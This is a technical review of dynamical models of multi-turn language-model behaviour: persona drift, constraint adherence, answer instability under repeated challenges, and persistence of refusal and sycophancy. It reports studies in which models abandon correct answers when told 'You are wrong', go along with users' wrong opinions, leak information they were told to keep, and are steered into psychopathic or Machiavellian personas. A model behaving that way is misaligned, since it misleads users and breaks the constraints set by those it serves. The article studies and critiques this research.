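In one of two experiments, Dongre and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2 7B rewrite a passage for eight turns under fixed constraints: exactly three bullet points, a formal academic tone, and 100 to 200 words. From the second turn on, the user made conflicting requests, such as making the text more conversational or including a personal anecdote. In some runs, the researchers repeated the constraints at turns 3 and 6. Divergence fluctuated without growing steadily, averaging about 15 for the 70B model and 17.5 for the 8B model.

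The other experiment used τ-bench, a test in which a simulated customer talks to a shop's or an airline's service agent. The model under test played the customer and had a goal and a profile to keep to. In one conversation, a customer told not to reveal a date of birth eventually gave it away. Reminders of the goal came at turns 4 and 7, and another model, o1, rated from 1 to 5 how well the customer's replies fitted the goal and profile.

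| Simulated customer | Divergence without reminders | Divergence with reminders | Change | Rating without reminders | Rating with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | −7% | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | −6% | 2.86 | 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | −12% | 2.69 | 3.42 |

These averages include the turns before the first reminder, so they may understate its effect. However, the measured similarity in meaning between the customer's replies and GPT-4.1's fell slightly for two of the three models. Dongre and colleagues also mention reductions in divergence of up to 30% and a perfect rating of 5.0. Those figures match a separate table, whose divergences below 0.6 and ratings above 4 are hard to reconcile with the τ-bench results above.

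### The equation and its fit

Their equation for the change from one turn to the next is

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t.$$

The function $g$ is the systematic change, $\eta_t$ is noise of at most $\epsilon$ in either direction, and $\delta_t$ is the effect of a reminder, which is zero on turns without one. With a restoring force, $g$ is negative when divergence is high and positive when it is low.

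To estimate it, they fitted a straight line to the changes in divergence in the rewriting task:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t.$$

A negative $b$ counts as evidence of a restoring force. The expected change is zero at $D^* = -a/b$, which they call the equilibrium. This is the earlier linear example with carry-over $s = 1 + b$, so $b = -0.2$ would mean that 80% of a deviation remains after each turn.

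All six fitted slopes were negative and remained so across their bootstrap intervals. Dongre and colleagues conclude that the restoring force is real.

### What independent noise gives

The trouble is that a negative slope appears even if there is no force at all. Suppose that divergence at each turn is a fixed average plus fresh noise,

$$D_t = \mu + e_t,$$

where the noise terms $e_t$ are independent and have variance $\sigma^2$. Nothing carries over from one turn to the next. The change is then $D_{t+1} - D_t = e_{t+1} - e_t$. Its covariance with $D_t$ is $-\sigma^2$, because $e_t$ enters the change with a minus sign and $e_{t+1}$ is unrelated to it. A regression slope is this covariance divided by the variance of $D_t$, so

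$$b = \frac{-\sigma^2}{\sigma^2} = -1.$$

The average change is zero, so the intercept is $a = \mu$ and the "equilibrium" $-a/b$ is also $\mu$, the plain average. The change has variance $2\sigma^2$ and the line accounts for $\sigma^2$ of it, so the share of variance explained, $R^2$, is one half.

After a die lands on six, the next throw is usually lower, and after a one it is usually higher, although nothing pulls the die toward 3.5. More generally, if a series fluctuates around a constant level and successive values have a correlation of $r$, regressing each change on the current value gives a slope $b = r - 1$, which is negative unless the values never change. Testing whether $b$ is below zero therefore cannot distinguish a restoring force from noise. The test should compare $b$ with −1, the slope expected when successive values are independent.

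| Model | Reminders | Slope $b$ | Standard error | Carry-over $1+b$ | Equilibrium | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | no | −0.957 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 1.8 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4.1 | yes | −1.250 | 0.43 | −0.25 | 0.6 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | no | −1.049 | 0.47 | −0.05 | 14.8 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | yes | −1.007 | 0.73 | −0.01 | 15.7 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | −1.432 | 0.40 | −0.43 | 20.4 | 0.72 |
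| Llama 3.1 8B | yes | −2.444 | 1.01 | −1.44 | 17.6 | 0.54 |

The standard errors are reconstructed from the slopes and $R^2$ values, assuming each line was fitted to seven points, the number of changes in an eight-turn conversation. The rank correlations that Dongre and colleagues report support this assumption, since all six match values that seven points can produce. If it is correct, every slope is less than 1.5 standard errors from −1. Three slopes are within 0.05 of −1, and two of the $R^2$ values are 0.494, almost exactly the value expected from independent noise.

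The most informative rows compare GPT-4.1 with itself. The true divergence there should be close to zero, leaving almost nothing for a force to act on, yet the regression finds a force about as strong as for Llama 70B.

### When the slope is too steep

The slope $b$ can also be too negative for divergence to settle at $D^*$. Each turn multiplies a deviation from $D^*$ by $1 + b$, and the deviation shrinks only if this factor is between −1 and 1, which requires a slope between −2 and 0. If the slope is between −2 and −1, divergence overshoots $D^*$ at every turn, but by less each time.

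The last slope in the table, −2.444, is outside this range. Taken literally, it describes an oscillation that grows by 44% per turn. A deviation of 1 would become −1.4, then 2.1, then −3.0, and after seven turns would be about 13 times its original size. The conversation would then move away from the fitted "equilibrium" of 17.6.

The 8B model probably did not return to an equilibrium level. The variance of its changes relative to the variance of its levels, which is $b^2$ divided by $R^2$, is 11. In a series that fluctuates around a constant level, this ratio cannot exceed 4. A large jump at the end would explain the excess, because the final divergence contributes to the last change but isn't among the seven starting levels. With only seven points, one such jump can also determine the slope. Dongre and colleagues describe a shift in all models at turn 8, when the conflicting instructions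 became impossible to reconcile.

Short series also bias estimates of carry-over downward. *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes* (2020) describes the usual estimates as severely biased for series of fewer than 50 observations. A standard approximation of the shortfall is $(1+3s)/n$, where $s$ is the true carry-over and $n$ is the number of observations. With eight turns and a true carry-over of 0.8, the estimate would be about 0.4 too low, so a slow return would look like a fast one.

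Errors in measuring divergence have the same effect. If half the variance in the scores is measurement noise, the correlation between successive scores is half the true carry-over. The results therefore don't prove that divergence has no memory, because either independent noise or a slow process hidden under noise could produce them. A state-space model, which estimates the underlying state and the measurement noise separately, could distinguish the two given enough turns.

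### What a reminder changes

The fitted equilibria give mixed evidence on reminders. With them, the 8B model's equilibrium fell from 20.4 to 17.6, but the 70B model's rose from 14.8 to 15.7. Dongre and colleagues nevertheless describe a consistent downward shift.

They also give a bound on how far divergence can be from its equilibrium:

$$|D_t - D^*| \le \lambda^t\,|D_0 - D^*| + \frac{\epsilon - \bar\delta}{1-\lambda},$$

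where $\bar\delta$ is the average strength of the reminders and $\lambda$ is a carry-over between 0 and 1. Only one of the six fitted carry-overs, the 0.04 for GPT-4.1, is in this range. The bound also fails in the case it is supposed to explain. When reminders outweigh the noise, $\bar\delta$ is larger than $\epsilon$ and the last term is negative. The first term shrinks toward zero over time, so the bound eventually requires a distance to be less than a negative number.

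A reminder should move the equilibrium itself, and the error comes from treating it as reducing the distance to the old equilibrium. With a reminder of strength $\delta$ at every turn, the corrected model would settle around $D^* - \delta/(1-\lambda)$, and in the long run noise would move it at most $\epsilon/(1-\lambda)$ from that level.

Occasional reminders work differently in this model, because each one's effect fades at the same rate as any other deviation. The carry-overs in the table are near zero, so almost nothing would be left after one turn. If a reminder has a lasting effect, this is more likely because the reminder or the reply it produced stays in the transcript and changes the rule for all later turns.

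The observations are better supported than the theory. Divergence did not grow steadily over these few turns, and in τ-bench, reminders lowered it and raised the ratings for all three models. That may be enough for a practitioner deciding whether to try reminders. But if the slope is −1, the fitted line adds nothing to a forecast, because the predicted next value is always the average of the earlier ones.

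### Longer conversations

Eight turns is a short conversation, and other researchers have also looked for a plateau. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked 12 models for yes-or-no judgments on code, forum comments and meals after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier judgments, most of which had gone the same way. The earlier judgments shifted the next one by about five percentage points on average, and the shift did not depend on how many there were. Temkit says this result fits the equilibrium account of Dongre and colleagues.

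The plateau is equally consistent with an effect that appears at once and then stays constant, because the shortest history already had five judgments. The plateau also doesn't appear in every case. In a closer analysis of Llama 3.2 3B, the probability that the first word was "yes" was 0.04 to 0.13 higher after 50 turns than after five.

Temkit also placed five one-sided judgments at the beginning, at the end or throughout an otherwise balanced 50-turn history. With a carry-over of 0.9 per turn, less than 1% of the effect of five early judgments should remain 45 turns later, but the shift was 0.36 for early judgments and 0.39 for late ones. This is not clear evidence against a return to equilibrium, because balanced histories alone had shifted the same two models' answers by 0.30 and 0.45. The five one-sided judgments may have added little, leaving no deviation to recover from.

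In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) tested the equilibrium account on research proposals. Models wrote a proposal that had to satisfy a list of constraints, and over six turns the user pressed for more novelty, a stronger design and extra components. The share of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's proposals that stretched or broke a constraint rose from 42% at the first turn to 79% at the second, and then only to 87% by the fifth. GPT-5.4's adherence barely changed.

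Complexity, by contrast, rose by 1.13 points on a five-level scale at the second turn and by another 0.51 by the fifth, averaged over both models. Kruthof calls the support for the equilibrium account "Partial". Whether the same conversations seem to have reached an equilibrium depends on which score one plots, so an attractor location belongs to a particular score and not to the whole conversation. Complexity may also have kept rising simply because the user kept asking for more.

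Reminders helped only some models. When Kruthof had the models restate the brief after the second and fourth turns, the rate of non-compliant proposals fell from 55% to 36% for Qwen3-235B, but only from 93% to 92% for Llama 3.3 70B. The models could recite the constraints correctly while breaking them, so forgetting was not the problem.

### A common level from different starts

Conversations that start at very different points but end at the same level are a stronger sign of an equilibrium. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with groups of 30 copies of one model that discussed climate change, vaccines or gun control. Each copy had an assigned stance, from complete disagreement (−1) to complete agreement (1). A program scored every post by whether its embedding was closer to that of a text for or against the proposition.

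They compared several rules for how an opinion $z$ changes. The most useful ingredient was a pull toward a fixed opinion $b$:

$$z(t+1) = \lambda_{\text{self}}\,z(t) + \lambda_{\text{neigh}}\,\bar z(t) + \lambda_0\,z(0) + \lambda_b\,b.$$

Here $\bar z$ is the average opinion of the copies whose posts this copy can see, $z(0)$ is this copy's assigned stance, and the four weights add up to 1. The rule was fitted to some runs and tested on others with different mixtures of starting stances. Adding the pull reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by 81% to 88% for Llama 3.1 and by 56% to 66% for Qwen 3. For Gemma 3, it reduced the error on two topics but not on climate change.

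The fitted weight of the pull was between 0.17 and 0.37, and the weight of the assigned stance never exceeded 0.04. For Llama 3.1 on climate change, the estimates imply that a group with an average stance of −0.5 would settle at about 0.60, and one with an average of 0.5 at about 0.66. Independent noise cannot explain this because it cannot move the average of a whole group, although it can make single opinions look as if they return to an average.

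However, a change in what the program scored might explain part of the convergence. Until a copy first posted, its opinion was the score of the prompt that assigned its stance. If posts generally score closer to one value than these prompts do, opinions would appear to converge as soon as the copies began posting. Fitting the rule only from each copy's first post onward would remove this problem.

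The results also give little information about the speed of drift. A copy that did not post during a time step kept its old score, so the weight on its own opinion, 0.60 to 0.70, depends on the length of the steps. Probine and colleagues call the size of this weight an artefact of the time scale. The experiment predicts where the attractor lies for new starting mixtures, which Dongre and colleagues did not attempt, but it does not give a drift rate per turn.

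### Pushing a conversation and waiting

The direct way to measure a restoring force is to disturb a conversation and watch it recover. An experimenter copies a conversation at some turn, adds a disturbance to one copy, and continues both with the same user messages. Averaged over many pairs, the noise cancels. In the linear model, the difference between the copies after $k$ turns is

$$d(k) = s^k\,d(0).$$

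With a carry-over of 0.6, a push of 4 points leaves differences of 2.4, 1.4 and 0.9 over the next three turns. Independent noise around a fixed level predicts no difference after the first turn. If the difference stops shrinking before it reaches zero, the push has moved the equilibrium. If the speed of return matches the carry-over estimated from long, undisturbed conversations, the dynamical model has passed a test that no regression on the same data can provide.

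*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) comes close to this design. A user repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, then withdrew the claim or asked the model to ignore it. Shnaidman compared the probability of the wrong answer afterwards with that in a fresh conversation, using seven open models and two sets of 500 questions. After an ordinary request to start afresh, Mistral 7B's probability of giving the wrong answer was still 0.66 higher than in a fresh conversation on one set and 0.25 higher on the other. Requests and retractions that left the history in place restored normal behaviour in only two or three of the 14 combinations of model and question set, while deleting the history restored it in all 14.

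The models therefore had no strong tendency to return while the disturbance was still in the transcript. But Shnaidman measured the answer immediately after the withdrawal, without letting the conversation move on to other subjects, so a slow return remains possible.

The transcript also matters in longer runs. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) had GPT-4o-mini continue its own text for 30 steps and inserted foreign text along the way. A change counted as lasting if the text left its original cluster of similar texts, which Kaplanski calls a "basin", and was still outside it at the end. When the model was given only the latest 12,000 characters, inserting 400 tokens caused a lasting change in about 36% of runs. When it was given the whole history, inserting 400 tokens did so in about 50% of runs, and inserting 1,500 tokens in about 75% to 80%.

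With the shorter memory, the inserted text had usually dropped out of the input before the final measurement, so the apparent recovery may be due to the loss of that text. Kaplanski also ran pairs without any insertion, and these ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. Without this baseline, the test would have counted a good deal of ordinary randomness as an effect of the insertion.

Groups of models can recover almost at once. In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026), after a group had agreed on a label, the experimenters forced one member to use a different one. In 73 such cases, this added an average of 1.08 rounds of disagreement, and no group changed its label. But the other members were still using the old label, so the quick return reflects their influence on that member and does not show whether a model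 alone would go back.

A score taken right after a disturbance can also miss failures that appear later. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) compared disturbed and undisturbed runs of AI agents working on scientific problems. For two kinds of disturbance, 74% and 58% of the resulting failures appeared only after at least two further turns, when the agent used the affected information.

A slow return is just as easy to miss. In *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026), a program outside the model stored and updated each agent's emotional state, with an inertia that the researchers chose. At an inertia of 0.95, no agent recovered from a conflict before the dialogue ended, even though the other side had made peace. If inertia works like the carry-over in the linear model, a deviation takes about 45 turns to shrink by 90%.

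## Two-state Markov chains of behaviour across turns

Some behaviours can be labelled yes or no at each turn, such as whether a reply is in character, whether the model refuses a request, or whether an answer is correct. These labels turn a conversation into a sequence of ones and zeros, and the simplest dynamical model of that sequence is a two-state Markov chain.

### Two switching probabilities

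Suppose that a reply in character is followed by one out of character with probability 0.2, and that the persona returns after a reply out of character with probability 0.1. If a share $a(t)$ of conversations is in character at turn $t$, the share at the next turn is

$$a(t+1) = 0.8\,a(t) + 0.1\,(1 - a(t)) = 0.7\,a(t) + 0.1.$$

This is the linear rule from the first section. With a probability $p$ of leaving the persona and $q$ of returning to it, the long-run share and the carry-over are

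$$a^* = \frac{q}{p+q}, \qquad s = 1 - p - q.$$

Here the share of conversations in character settles at 0.1/0.3, or one third. The carry-over is 0.7, so any deviation from that share halves in about 1.9 turns. If all conversations start in character, 80%, 66%, 56% and 49% of them are in character over the next four turns. On average, a conversation stays in character for five turns at a time and out of character for ten.

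The carry-over also equals the probability that a reply is in character after an in-character reply (0.8) minus the probability that it is in character after an out-of-character reply (0.1). It would be zero if the previous label made no difference. Dividing both switching probabilities by ten leaves the long-run share at one third but raises the half-life to about 23 turns.

### Asking again nine times

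In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) applied this model to right and wrong answers. They gave two small language models, GPT-4.1 nano and Gemini 1.5 Flash, multiple-choice questions and then repeated one of three messages nine times, either "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong". The language models had to reply with a single letter and no reasoning, which helps to explain their low scores on the 2,985 mathematics problems from the MathQA test.

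| Model | Message | First turn | Lowest in ten turns | Predicted long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | Think again | 30.3% | 24.6% | 25.9% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Are you sure? | 31.6% | 26.8% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | You are wrong | 31.5% | 19.1% | 21.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Think again | 40.7% | 30.1% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Are you sure? | 41.4% | 36.4% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | You are wrong | 41.0% | 29.1% | 29.9% |

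Gemini's accuracy varied by only 0.2 to 2.8 points when 500 of the questions were repeated without these messages, so the messages probably caused most of the decline.

Long-run accuracy was also lower than first-turn accuracy on most of the other tests. In a variant with five further turns, each message included a rewording of the question, and the models could reason before answering. The predicted loss was 2 to 6 points for GPT-4o on a general knowledge test and 13 to 35 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku on MathQA, where "You are wrong" caused the largest loss. On a set of opinion questions, accuracy could only fall from its starting value of 100%, because the first answer counted as correct.

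The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test on which GPT-4.1 nano's accuracy rose from about 10% to about 12%. He and colleagues suggest that random switching turned some wrong guesses into right ones. Random switching could also explain part of the decline on MathQA. Each problem has five options, so a model that kept guessing at random would end at 20%, close to GPT-4.1 nano's long-run accuracy of 21.8% under "You are wrong".

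### How good the forecast is

To test the chain, He and colleagues estimated the switching probabilities from 80% of the questions. They then used the first-turn accuracy on the remaining 20% to predict the accuracy at every later turn. With "Think again" on MathQA, the prediction for turn 10 was off by 0.38 points for GPT-4.1 nano and 3.76 for Gemini. For Gemini, a prediction of no change would have been off by about 10 points. This is among the clearest predictions on held-out data in work on conversational dynamics, although it concerns answers and not personas.

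A stricter baseline would predict turn-10 accuracy on the test questions from turn-10 accuracy on the 80% of questions used for estimation. The test set had about 600 questions, so chance differences between the two sets would give this baseline a standard error of about two points. One of the chain's two errors is smaller than that and the other is larger, so these results do not show that the chain predicts better than the baseline.

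The match also follows partly from how the switching probabilities are estimated. Among the questions used for estimation, the number of switches from wrong to right answers minus the number from right to wrong equals the net change in right answers. Probabilities estimated from all ten turns will therefore reproduce most of the overall decline, whatever caused it. A harder test would be to estimate them from the first few turns and forecast the rest.

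Forecasts for individual questions were much worse. Giving every question the same probability $a$ of a right answer, where $a$ is the average accuracy, produces a mean squared error of $a(1-a)$. For GPT-4.1 nano under "Think again", this is between 0.19 and 0.21, depending on the turn. The chain's error was 0.193, so it barely predicted which answers would be right, even though it gave the closest forecast of the average.

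Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, asked eight models to reconsider their answers for five rounds, showing them only the latest answer each time, which makes the procedure a transmission chain. They used the first round alone to estimate how often a right answer stayed right and how often a wrong one became right. They then used the two-state formula to predict accuracy across all five rounds, and their plots show a close match with the measured accuracy.

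When the starting accuracy of Llama 3 8B was set to values from 0% to 100%, its accuracy converged on the same level each time. This is good evidence for an attractor, though only in a transmission chain.

### When the average matches and the chain is wrong

A Markov chain can predict average accuracy perfectly and still mispredict how individual answers change. For example, suppose a model's answers to half the questions never change, and its answers to the other half flip between right and wrong with probability 0.5 at every turn. Half the answers in each group start out right.

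A quarter of all answers flip at each turn, in equal numbers in both directions, so the pooled chain has switching probabilities of 0.25 and 0.25. It predicts that accuracy will stay at 50%, which is correct. It also predicts how many answers will differ in correctness from the first turn. After two turns, these are the answers that flipped exactly once:

$$0.25 \times 0.75 + 0.75 \times 0.25 = 37.5\%.$$

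Only half the questions can change, and half of those differ from their starting point after two turns, so the true figure is 25% of all questions.

| Turns after the first | Predicted share changed | True share changed | Accuracy, predicted and true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 43.8% | 25% | 50% |
| Long run | 50% | 25% | 50% |

The pooled chain has a carry-over of 0.5, although earlier turns don't affect the answers in either group of questions. The fixed answers depend only on the question, and the others are coin tosses. The carry-over appears because a right answer at one turn makes it more likely that the question is one the model always gets right.

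Sociologists met this problem in the 1950s. Singer and Spilerman (1976), in *Some Methodological Issues in the Analysis of Longitudinal Surveys*, describe how Blumen, Kogan and McCarthy fitted a Markov chain to quarterly records of the industries in which Americans worked. The chain predicted too few people in their original industry after four, eight and eleven quarters, and the gap grew with time. A "mover-stayer" model did better. It assumes that a fraction $\sigma$ of people never move, and that the others follow a Markov chain and are in their original state after $k$ steps with probability $m(k)$. The share of the whole population in its original state is then

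$$\sigma + (1-\sigma)\,m(k).$$

In the example with questions, both $\sigma$ and $m(k)$ are 0.5, which gives 75% unchanged at every later turn.

Answers that never change matter most when a forecast extends beyond the data. With "Are you sure?", Gemini's accuracy never fell below 36.4%, but its predicted long-run accuracy was 25.8%. At least 68% of the initial gap to that level therefore remained after nine steps, which implies a carry-over of at least 0.958 and a half-life of at least 16 turns. At a carry-over of 0.958, about 3.1% of right answers would become wrong at each turn, and about 1.1% of wrong answers would become right. If 1.5% of wrong answers became right instead, the long-run accuracy would be 32%.

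The chain also assumes that every answer will eventually change. If most of Gemini's right answers would never change, accuracy would level off well above 25.8%. Some answers might also change for a few turns and then settle. The usual mover-stayer model excludes this possibility because it fixes at the start which answers can change. *A mover-stayer model with time-dependent stayer fraction* (2025) describes that assumption as often unrealistic.

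The experiment by Yang and colleagues with different starting accuracies tests for permanent stayers. In the half-and-half example, long-run accuracy would be 75% if all answers started right and 25% if all started wrong. Llama 3 8B reached the same long-run accuracy from every start, so few of its answers can have been permanently fixed.

### Which behaviours persist

*Old Habits Die Hard* covers three behaviours: factually wrong answers, refusals, and sycophancy (going along with a user's opinion or self-doubt). Simhi and colleagues ran 100 conversations of 20 turns for each combination of three open models and six question sets. Each turn had a new question, as similar as possible to the one before.

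They measure persistence by adding the probability that a behaviour continues to the probability that its absence continues. This sum is the trace of the transition matrix, and subtracting 1 gives the carry-over. The first two columns of numbers below are averages over the three models.

| Behaviour | Similar questions in a row | Shuffled questions | Same question, Llama 3.1 8B only |
|---|---|---|---|
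| Wrong answers (Natural Questions) | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Wrong answers (TriviaQA) | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Refusal (SORRY-Bench) | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Refusal (Do-Not-Answer) | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Sycophancy, user unsure but right | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Sycophancy, user confident but wrong | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

With similar questions, refusal persisted most and wrong answers least. Even for refusal, a carry-over of 0.58 means a half-life of 1.3 turns, so the chain predicts that the first reply has almost no effect after ten turns. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave similar results for wrong answers and sycophancy, with carry-overs between −0.01 and 0.40. Simhi and colleagues did not test these models on refusal because filters outside them can also block requests.

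These carry-overs could arise without any memory, because neighbouring questions resemble each other. Suppose a model refuses 90% of questions on half the topics and 10% on the other half, and ignores everything earlier in the conversation. If every conversation stays on one topic, the probability of a refusal after a refusal is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, as is the probability of an answer after an answer. The carry-over would be 0.64, slightly higher than the measured values for refusal.

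When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions, the average carry-over fell from 0.31 to 0.06. They conclude that history has a strong effect only in a coherent conversation. But a model without memory would show the same fall, because consecutive questions no longer have similar chances of a refusal. So we can't tell from the shuffled results how much of the original 0.31 was due to memory.

### Longer histories

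The same problem affects their finding that labels from two and three turns back still matter. To measure the influence of the label $k$ turns back, they compare the probability that the behaviour occurs next after $k$ consecutive turns with it to the probability after $k-1$ such turns preceded by one without it. The difference is largest for the previous turn.

In the half-and-half example, a question with two right answers in a row gets a third with probability 0.83, because most such questions are ones the model always gets right. If the earlier answer was wrong and the later one right, the question must be a coin toss, so the probability that the next answer is right is 0.5. The label from two turns back therefore changes the forecast by 33 percentage points, even though the conversation has no memory. Singer and Spilerman report a similar objection by the sociologist James Coleman, who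 compared adding longer histories to a Markov chain with fitting ever more complicated curves to irregular data.

### Angles between hidden states

Simhi and colleagues also looked for persistence inside the networks. They recorded the hidden state at the first token of each answer, 85% of the way through the layers. They averaged these hidden states separately over turns with and without a behaviour, then measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 6 to 14 degrees for wrong answers, 15 to 28 for sycophancy and 34 to 67 for refusal.

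Across the 18 combinations of model and question set, behaviours with larger angles tended to persist more (rank correlation 0.78). When the label changed from one turn to the next, the hidden state rotated through only about 77% of the angle on average, as if part of the previous state remained. Simhi and colleagues call this a "geometric trap", but acknowledge they have not shown that the geometry causes the persistence.

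The shuffled conversations are evidence against a strong version of this idea, because the carry-over nearly disappeared while the angles stayed about the same. A large angle is therefore not enough to keep a model in one state. The 18 points also cluster by behaviour, so the correlation mostly reflects the ranking of refusal, sycophancy and wrong answers. A simpler possible explanation for the incomplete rotation is that similar questions produce similar hidden states, even when the model refuses one and answers the other.

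### Separating memory from differences between questions

*Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) distinguishes two explanations for why people who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed again. In true state dependence, unemployment itself harms their prospects, while in spurious state dependence, some people were always more likely to lose their jobs. One way to separate the two is to give each person a separate baseline in the regression, so that past unemployment can explain only departures from that person's usual level. For conversations, each question would get its own baseline, but with only ten turns per question, the estimated carry-over would be too low, as in other short series.

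Simhi and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B's replies to questions that appeared both after a turn with the behaviour and after one without it. The carry-over for refusal was then only 0.17 and 0.05 (last column of the table). Much of the original persistence therefore probably came from runs of similar questions, although the comparison is rough because the earlier figures average three models. More of the carry-over remained for sycophancy. But the previous question also differed between these histories, so the effect may not have come from the model's previous reply.

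When a user asks about the same question repeatedly, the order of right and wrong answers can show whether earlier answers affect later ones. If each question has its own fixed probability of a right answer and the conversation has no memory, then wrong, wrong, right, right (0011) must be exactly as common as wrong, right, wrong, right (0101), because both contain two right answers. In a conversation that begins with 0, the chain at the start of this section, with switching probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, would produce the first sequence 36 times as often as the second.

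*A nonparametric test for path dependence in discrete panel data* (Kasy, 2011) uses a related comparison to test whether the next state depends only on the current one. The sequences 1011 and 1101 start in the same state and contain the same transitions in a different order. If every question follows its own two-state chain with constant probabilities, the two sequences must be equally common, however much the questions differ. The test rejected this model for employment records from 13 European countries.

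A failure would not show which earlier turns matter. As Kasy notes, it could also come from merging several states into one. The label "wrong" merges up to four different answers to a MathQA problem, and a model choosing between the right answer and one wrong answer is more likely to recover than a model choosing between two wrong answers.

The most direct method is for researchers to write the conversation history themselves. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one or more words per turn and asked for the running total. They filled the earlier turns with invented answers, controlled what share of these were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. An update counted as correct if the model added the right amount to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake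 did not automatically make later updates count as wrong.

Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the experimenters raised the share of invented errors in the history. Because they chose the errors, differences between questions cannot explain the fall. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the first turn, so the length of the conversation had a separate effect. Larger models were no less affected by earlier mistakes, but models that reasoned before answering were largely unaffected by them. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) adds that such experiments involve only a transcript, whereas an agent's mistake can also remain in the files or systems it has changed.

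Sinha and colleagues changed the error rate of the whole history, which shows that earlier turns affect later ones but does not give the carry-over of a two-state chain. To estimate the carry-over for a persona, an experimenter could apply the push described in the previous section to only the latest reply, changing it from in character to out of character, and measure the change in how often the next reply is in character. Changing the reply two turns back while keeping the latest one fixed would test whether the next reply depends only on the latest one.

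## Personas as hypotheses that the conversation confirms or weakens

Another kind of dynamical model treats the state as the language model's implicit belief about which character is speaking. "Belief" here means only a set of probabilities. A language model trained to continue text by many kinds of writers predicts better if its predictions depend on what kind of writer produced the text so far. *R²A* (2026) summarises a related proposal, the Persona Selection Model of Marks, Lindsey and Olah. According to this proposal, pretraining gives a model the capacity to simulate many characters, and later training and the conversation together shape the one it expresses.

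On this account, every message is evidence about the speaker. Llama 2 may have gradually adopted its conversation partner's instruction because the partner's messages were evidence for a character who talks that way.

### Adding up the evidence

Let $c$ be the hypothesis that the speaker has a certain persona and $c'$ the hypothesis that it does not. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of $c$ against $c'$ by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the new message is under $c$ than under $c'$. Taking logarithms turns this into addition. If $L(t)$ is the log of the odds at turn $t$ and $m_t$ is the message, then

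$$L(t+1) = L(t) + \ln\frac{P(m_t \mid c)}{P(m_t \mid c')}.$$

The probability of the persona is $1/(1 + e^{-L})$, where $L$ is its log-odds. If a persona starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 and every turn doubles the odds, it reaches even odds at about turn ten, since $2^{10}$ is 1,024.

| Turn | 0 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds (to 1,000) | 1 | 16 | 128 | 1,024 | 8,192 | 65,536 |
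| Probability of the persona | 0.1% | 1.6% | 11% | 51% | 89% | 98% |

The evidence arrives at a constant rate, but a reader would see hardly any change in the replies for six turns and then a new character within the next six or seven.

Drift is fastest near even odds in this model, rather than at the start as in the linear model of the first section. A reminder that multiplies the odds by eight raises the persona's probability from 50% to 89%, but from 0.1% to only 0.8%. The log-odds also have a carry-over of exactly 1, so they have no attractor. They keep rising as long as the messages favour the persona, and fall only when there is evidence against it.

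The simulated student with ADHD fits this pattern poorly. Its score fell most steeply at the beginning, whereas the score of a well-established persona should stay steady for a while before it falls.

### Predicting the switching point

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) tested the account by changing a model's persona through in-context learning and activation steering. In-context learning involves putting examples of the desired behaviour in the prompt, while activation steering involves adding a multiple of some direction to the network's activations, as Lu and colleagues did with the Assistant Axis.

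The experimenters used five sets of 1,000 questions, on psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each question asked whether a statement was something the model would say. They filled the prompt with up to 128 earlier questions, all answered as the persona would answer them, and measured the probability that the next answer would also match the persona. "Yes" was the matching answer for only half the statements, so a model could not match the persona by agreeing with everything.

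Their formula for the log-odds after $N$ examples, with steering of strength $m$, is

$$L = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + a\,m.$$

The starting log-odds are $b$, the strength of the examples is $\gamma$, and $a$ is the effect of one unit of steering. An $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 makes each further example count for less than the one before. The model switches to the persona where $L = 0$, which happens at

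$$N^* = \left(-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

If the odds start at 1 to 1,000 and double with each example, with $\alpha = 0$, then $N^*$ is 10. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.3 increases $N^*$ to about 27, and steering that multiplies the starting odds by ten lowers it to 15.

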